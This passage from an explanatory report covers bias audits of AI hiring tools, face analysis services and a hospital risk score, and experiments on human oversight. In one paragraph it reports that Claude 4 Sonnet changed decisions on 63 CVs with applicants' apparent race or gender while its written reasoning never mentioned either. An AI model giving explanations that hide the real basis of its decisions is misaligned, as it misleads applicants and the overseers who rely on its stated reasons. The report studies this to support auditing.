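The last test used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under the top-10% instruction. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. The researchers suspected that Meta's statements about diversity had caused the gap, but it was about as large after they removed those statements. They do not know why the added details have this effect.

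An instruction to be selective matters even more when few applicants get an interview. If a model accepts 56% of one group and 50% of another, the impact ratio is 0.89. If it accepts 16% and 10%, the gap is still six points, but the ratio falls to 0.63.

Removing names from CVs does not fully prevent bias. Without names, models favoured applicants who belonged to alumni groups of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those with links to Georgetown or Emory.

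The models' written explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but neither appeared in its reasoning. An employer that relied on such text to explain a rejection could give the applicant a plausible account that left out the real reason.

These experiments used CVs from a single field and mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. Marks also works for Anthropic, which makes some of the models. But one counterexample is enough to show that a small gap on a short prompt does not guarantee a small gap in use. The result for GPT-5.4-mini may not hold in use either, because Gao and colleagues gave the models the employer's name and the job title but no description of the company's culture and no instruction to be selective.

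Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias inside the open models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared these numbers for texts about people of different races and found a direction, u, along which they differed. They then set every applicant's value in that direction to the midpoint between the two groups, b:

new numbers = old numbers − (value along u − b) × u

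For example, if the average value were 4 for texts about White people and −2 for texts about Black people, the model would use 1 for everyone. The researchers did the same for gender. The remaining gaps were usually below one percentage point and always below 2.5. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. However, only someone with access to a model's internal numbers can make this change, so a software company that rents a closed model would have to ask the model's developer to do it.

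### From the documented model to the deployed tool

Suppose the hypothetical Ghent company rebuilds its CV-screening tool around a rented language model. It tests the model, finds a small gap between groups, records the gap in its technical documentation and sells the tool to the logistics firm. Several organisations can then change the result.

| Part of the tool | Who controls it | How it could change the result |
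|---|---|---|
| Language model | Its developer | A new version may favour a different group |
| Prompt | Ghent company | Added details may create a gap |
| Software that extracts skills from CVs | Another supplier | It may miss skills that some groups describe differently |
| Cut-off and selection instructions | Logistics firm | A stricter standard may create or widen a gap |

An update can change both the size of the gap and the group it favours. Among OpenAI's models, the gap was 2.12 points in favour of White names in GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.61 points in favour of Black names in GPT-4o-mini, and close to zero in GPT-5.4-mini. If the Ghent company had tested GPT-3.5-turbo and then switched to GPT-4o-mini, its file for the logistics firm would have identified the wrong group as disadvantaged.

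The choice of screening model can also favour applicants who used the same model to write their CVs. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found, in simulations covering 24 occupations, that these applicants were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. This could become indirect discrimination if, say, older applicants used these models less, although it is not in itself discrimination on a protected characteristic.

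Bias can enter before the ranking starts. Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026), in *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, point out that a chatbot that interviews applicants may record fewer skills for people who describe themselves cautiously or write in a second language. They propose a test for this but have not yet measured the effect. If the Ghent company tested only the ranking, its test would start from skill profiles that might already be incomplete.

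Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that every component can pass its own test while the combined system discriminates. Suppose applicants must pass three automated stages, each from a different supplier, and women pass each stage at 90% of the men's rate. Each supplier could truthfully report that its stage meets the four-fifths rule, but women's overall rate would be only 73% of men's (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

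Their study reviews research and laws, with no new measurements. They claim that nobody could see enough to audit the whole system even if every company cooperated. This is too pessimistic about detecting bias. Without knowing how any component works, the logistics firm could send paired CVs through the complete tool, with its own settings, and count which ones reach the shortlist. Finding the cause is harder, because an auditor would have to replace or switch off one component at a time, and suppliers may refuse.

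Even when someone finds the cause of the discrimination, the company responsible may be unable to fix it, because an employer can't retrain its supplier's model and a supplier can't change an employer's cut-off. Courts are still deciding who is responsible. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which makes recruitment software, must face a class action alleging that its software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

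Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend retesting after every major update and at least once a quarter, and logging which version and settings produced each decision. The AI Act doesn't explicitly require a recruitment tool to log its version. Without such a log, an investigator might test a different version from the one that rejected the applicants.

### An experiment with HR and banking professionals

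The usual answer to these problems is that a person makes the final decision. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used the same argument to defend its fraud model.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether this works. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants, adding up numbers for five minutes and deciding how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI, though neither was a language model. The "generic" AI, which favoured men and Germans, used the applicants' gender and nationality, while the "fair" AI did not.

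Next, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. HR professionals earned more if the person they hired was good at sums, and bankers earned more if the person they lent to repaid more. The researchers randomly gave 474 of them advice from the fair AI, 477 advice from the generic AI and 460 no advice. They warned those who got the generic AI's advice that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

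The warning made no clear difference. Professionals followed both AIs equally often and rated them as equally fair. They chose the applicant the AI recommended most strongly only about 55% of the time, but they were no more likely to reject advice when it was discriminatory.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The preference for women disappeared when they used the fair AI and, according to the conference paper, turned into discrimination against women when they used the generic AI. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), repeats this in its summary, but its detailed analysis says that both AIs reduced gender discrimination and describes a reversal only among male professionals. The generic AI clearly pushed choices towards men, but it is less certain that women ended up worse off overall. The generic AI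 also made professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the fair AI did not remove German professionals' preference for Germans.

Human review also had a cost, as the average results of the chosen applicants show.

| | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums solved by the people HR professionals chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums if they had always followed the AI | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |
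| Repayment to bankers on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Repayment if they had always followed the AI | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |

The professionals did no better with AI than without it, and their unaided choices were about as good as random ones. Following the generic AI would have earned them the most, so they had a financial reason to accept its discrimination. But its advantage may be exaggerated, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of people.

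In later interviews, 13 of the professionals generally put their employer's interests first and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. What participants said about relying on AI did not predict how often they had followed it, so an employer can't check its oversight just by asking recruiters.

The experiment was simpler than real hiring. Participants saw six facts about each applicant, including gender and nationality, and were choosing someone to add up numbers, not a future colleague. A recruiter who reads a whole CV might notice a good reason to overrule an AI, but might also find it harder to see that the AI had favoured men.

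### An experiment with biased recommendations

People followed AI much more closely in an experiment at the University of Washington. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) showed 528 Americans descriptions of 16 jobs. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two qualified applicants were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth applicant was unqualified. The researchers excluded trials in which a participant chose that person, as well as trials affected by an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526 choices.

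In every remaining trial, the participant therefore chose two people from one group and one from the other. The next table shows how often White applicants were the majority of those chosen for high-status jobs. The impact ratios are calculated from these choices. For example, if 75% of participants choose a White majority, 87.5% of White applicants and 62.5% of the other applicants get an interview.

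| AI recommendations | AI favours White applicants | Participants favour White applicants | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 0.99 |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 0.98 |
| Moderate bias for White applicants | 74% | 75% | 0.71 |
| Severe bias for White applicants | 100% | 90% | 0.58 |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26% | 25% | 0.71 |
| Severe bias against White applicants | 0% | 9% | 0.57 |

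The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of three real language models. Participants reproduced it almost exactly. They resisted severe bias slightly, but the impact ratio still fell close to 0.5, the lowest possible value when everyone must choose at least one person from each group.

Even participants who called the AI's advice poor were influenced by it. When the AI recommended only non-White applicants, the share of these participants choosing a White majority for high-status jobs was about 45% lower than when there was no AI. Participants who called the advice unimportant largely ignored it when it matched a familiar stereotype, but not when it went against one. They may have recognised the familiar kind of bias more quickly.

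The study also tested whether bias training helps. Before choosing applicants, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link a racial group with high or low status. *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, an article in the trade publication HCAMag, reports that taking the test reduced bias by 13%. That claim is too strong, because none of the direct comparisons behind the figure was statistically significant.

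This experiment probably overstates how closely a recruiter would follow an AI. The qualified applicants were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by accepting a recommendation. The participants were paid and took part online, and many had little or no hiring experience. Every applicant was a man, and the researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. HCAMag quotes the senior researcher, Aylin Caliskan, as saying that real hiring data are almost impossible to obtain.

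But real reviewers, like these participants, have no reason to object to any one recommendation when all five CVs they see are good. The bias becomes visible only across many vacancies, so reading each CV more carefully would not reveal it.

### What a test of the model says about the final decision

People followed AI at different rates in the two experiments, and this changes what a test of the model can predict. Suppose recruiters working alone would select 27% of men and 32% of women. They now use a tool, follow it in a fixed share of cases chosen at random, and otherwise decide as before.

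| What the model recommends | Final result if recruiters follow it 20% of the time | Final result if they follow it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of men, 20% of women | 29.6% of men, 29.6% of women | 37.4% of men, 22.4% of women |
| 30% of men, 30% of women | 27.6% of men, 31.6% of women | 29.4% of men, 30.4% of women |

The biased model has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the recruiters' opposite bias can cancel this completely. If they follow the model more often, the final ratio is 0.60. The equal model never produces exactly equal decisions, because some of the recruiters' preference remains.

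Recruiters may also follow a model's advice more often for some groups than for others. If a model recommends 30% of each sex, and recruiters accept 90% of its recommendations for men but 70% for women, they select 27% of men and 21% of women. The model's documentation would correctly report a ratio of 1.00 between the rates for women and men, but the ratio after the recruiters' decisions would be 0.78.

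A failed test of the model is therefore a good reason to investigate, especially if recruiters have little time to overrule the model. Passing shows only that the model treated the tested CVs equally under the tested prompt. The test does not measure which recommendations recruiters reject.

To find out, the logistics firm would have to record each recommendation beside the final decision and compare both across groups. It could also hide the recommendations from recruiters for a random tenth of applications, much as the Joint Research Centre gave some professionals no advice. Comparing the recruiters' choices with and without recommendations would show how the tool changes them.

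## Two outside audits followed by changes: face analysis and a hospital risk score

In New York, researchers could not tell whether employers' tools improved after an audit. Two older American studies offer better evidence. The first tested face analysis, and when the researchers repeated their test, they found much lower error rates. The second examined a score that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The company behind the score then confirmed the bias and helped test a correction.

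### Photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial services that guess a person's sex from a photograph (*Gender Shades*, 2018). Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, offered the services to developers to build into other software. The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker.

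| Share given the wrong sex | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

None of the companies' documentation reported accuracy on existing test sets for this task. Those sets would have hidden much of the problem anyway. In IJB-A, a US government set of face images, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. At the error rates in the table, Microsoft's service would have had an overall error rate of 2.2% on a set with that mix of people, instead of 6.3%.

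Photographs from the African parliaments tended to be of lower quality, which might have explained the gap. The researchers therefore looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. The South African portraits included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so their error rate of zero is imprecise, but the result suggests that photo quality is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

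### The repeat test

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same portraits, adding Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | Named in the first study? | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
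|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about six months. Their error rates for lighter-skinned men hardly changed because they were already close to zero. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 percentage points, the smallest improvement of the three. With about 270 darker-skinned women in the test, the 95% confidence interval for that fall runs from roughly 10 to 25 points, so chance cannot explain even IBM's improvement.

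IBM published a much lower error rate for darker-skinned women, 3.5%, from its own version of the test, which counted only answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence. Suppose the software misclassifies 17 of 100 women but reports more than 99% confidence for only 58 of them, including two it gets wrong. Counting only those 58 gives an error rate of 3.4% and leaves out the other 15 mistakes. This filter can also exclude more answers for some groups than for others, since the first study had found IBM's software least confident about darker-skinned women.

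The researchers' figures leave out faces that the software failed to detect. A service that often failed to detect darker-skinned women's faces could therefore look better than it was.

### Was publicity the cause?

IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, which is direct evidence that the study influenced them. The researchers also think that naming several competitors at once pressured each one to improve, because none wanted to be last.

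The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence because nobody had tested them in 2017. All face analysis software might have been improving, with Amazon and Kairos starting from higher error rates. If Amazon had started with an error rate of 49%, for example, it would have improved as much as IBM without being named. Five companies are also too few to separate the effect of publicity from differences in size, data and investment. The publicity had also reached at least one of the companies used for comparison, since Kairos had responded publicly to the first study.

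A later test makes the publicity explanation more convincing. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested services from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019, after the repeat test had named Amazon. No earlier audit had covered Clarifai. The test used photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the same four groups, and the services had to estimate age as well as sex. An age estimate counted as correct if it was within eight years. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the groups with the best and worst results.

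| Company | Gap for sex (percentage points) | Gap for age (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 |

In 2018 Amazon's gap between the sexes had been 31.4 points. The photographs were different this time, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but again the companies that researchers had named did well and the one they had not named did badly. The result also makes it less likely that Microsoft had merely tuned its service to portraits of parliamentarians. However, the celebrity photographs came from a public data set, which the companies might have used for training.

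The gaps for age suggest that companies fixed the faults researchers had measured and left others alone. Raji and colleagues offer this explanation cautiously. No earlier audit had measured age, so those gaps might once have been even larger, and all three services performed worst on age.

In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a more consequential task, checking whether two photographs showed the same person. The algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as White faces, depending on the algorithm. African American women generally had the highest rates. These results are consistent with the repeat test, because matching faces and guessing sex are different tasks. The figures are too old to describe today's products, but they show that customers could not take the improvement in *Gender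 Shades* as proof that a company's face recognition was fair.

The companies made larger changes in June 2020. IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell its software to the police until there was a national law. These decisions followed mass protests against racism in the United States. Campaigners and politicians had cited *Gender Shades* in their demands, but its effect on these decisions is much harder to isolate than its effect on the 2018 updates.

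### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

The hospital score had a different fault, which better data on Black patients would not have fixed. US health systems used it to find people with complex health needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared patients' scores with signs of illness in their medical records. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

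The model predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Hospitals and insurers record costs routinely, and sick people usually cost more, so cost seemed a convenient measure of need. But Black patients had less access to care, and the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. The model correctly predicted that this lower spending would continue, and hospitals treated the lower cost as a sign of better health.

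In Amsterdam, the labels from past investigations may have been wrong because staff judged some groups more harshly. The hospital's cost records could produce this bias even if they were accurate. The following invented example has 100 Black and 100 White patients with the same illnesses.

| Chronic conditions | Patients in each group | Yearly cost per White patient | Yearly cost per Black patient |
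|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| 3 | 30 | $9,000 | $6,000 |
| 4 | 20 | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| 6 | 10 | $18,000 | $12,000 |

Suppose a model predicts every patient's cost correctly, and the hospital helps everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000. The hospital selects 30 White patients and 10 Black patients. An auditor who checks the predictions against actual costs will find 100% accuracy in both groups, so the false positive, false negative and false discovery rates are all zero. Yet a White patient with four conditions gets help, while a Black patient with the same number does not. If the hospital gave the same 40 places to the sickest patients, 20 would go to each group.

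Comparing selection rates would reveal a gap here, since the impact ratio is 0.33. The company could reply that White patients do cost more. To answer that, an auditor has to measure need separately, for example by the number of chronic conditions, instead of relying on the outcome the developer chose.

Using data from real patients, Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, or about 2.6 times as many Black patients for a fixed number of places. This estimate assumes that the disparity disappears completely. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) presents it as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, which is too optimistic because a new target might remove only part of the disparity.

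### What the company tested

The study did not name the product, but journalists identified its maker as Optum, a large US health services company. Obermeyer and colleagues report that the company repeated their analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores would have had. The researchers and the company then used the same data and training method to make the model predict a combination of health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

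These tests used past records. There is no clear public evidence of whether Optum put the new target into the product it sold, when hospitals might have installed it, or whether more Black patients then received help. The case shows that a company can confirm an outside finding and, in tests, correct most of the bias, but the 84% figure doesn't measure a change in patients' care.

Documentation could have helped in a way that an accuracy test could not, because the company would have had to state in a file like the one the EU AI Act requires that the score predicted cost. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to go further and ask who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and why a proxy represents the real goal. Otherwise, they argue, an audit may certify an unfair policy "with impressive technical documentation".

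They believe that such questions would have made it impossible to treat the difference between cost and need as a minor detail. A developer could still answer that cost is a standard measure of need, and a reader without medical records could not easily disprove that, so the questions are most useful when the auditor can also test the answers.

### How often audits lead to changes

Famous cases like these make audits seem to work more often than they do, because people remember the successes. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms and consultants. They conclude that only some audits lead to the accountability the auditors want, and that effects such as product recalls, redesigns or new company policies are fairly uncommon.

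The reviewers defined an effect broadly, even including press coverage of an overlooked harm. But they warn that the impact of an academic audit is often unclear when the audit is published. A company might correct a fault a year later without announcing it, or promise a correction and never make it. The review therefore can't provide a success rate, which would require retesting the audited systems. An earlier review of 62 audits, *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), also identified replication as future work.

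Academic audits produced the most visible changes when they publicly named a company and attracted attention from journalists, activists or regulators. Outside academia, the legal campaign group Foxglove helped to overturn the use of a grading algorithm for British school-leaving exams and to stop an algorithm that sorted visa applications. Birhane and colleagues usually found no clear statement of the effects of audits by consulting firms. Clients pay for these audits and often keep the results private.

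*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organisations come to abandon algorithms, found that large audits of a particular system were highly effective. But critics often struggled to run them because they could not send test cases to software that only an organisation's staff could use. A study of abandoned algorithms cannot show how many others stayed in use after a damning audit. *Outsider Oversight* credits outside audits with recalls, redesigns and successful lawsuits, but notes that proposed laws tend to focus on audits that companies commission and control.

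### What the two cases had in common

In both cases, people could identify the product, the researchers published a number that was hard to dismiss, and someone could repeat the test. The face analysis researchers kept a fixed set of portraits and tested services open to any developer. The hospital researchers described a comparison that the company could run on its own records.

Many audits lack the last of these. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier TikTok audits were hard to repeat because the videos kept changing and some researchers had not released the recommendations they had collected. If a second test gives a different result, nobody can tell whether the company changed its algorithm or users posted different videos.

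Repeating a test also requires careful statistics. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) simulated audits before and after updates to simple models. Methods that gave more definite answers were not consistently more reliable, and some wrongly indicated that a disparity had fallen. An auditor should therefore decide in advance how large a reduction would matter and report the margin of error. The auditor should also report each group's results, because a gap can close when the system becomes worse for the group it used to favour.

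The face analysis companies' overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so their fairer products were also better ones to sell. Optum could test its correction without collecting new data. A company may be less willing to act when a correction costs money or customers, as Meta's system for evening out the delivery of adverts did.

A public, repeatable finding is not always enough to bring about change. Sweden's benefit fraud model is an example, where the agency that used the model had no competitors.
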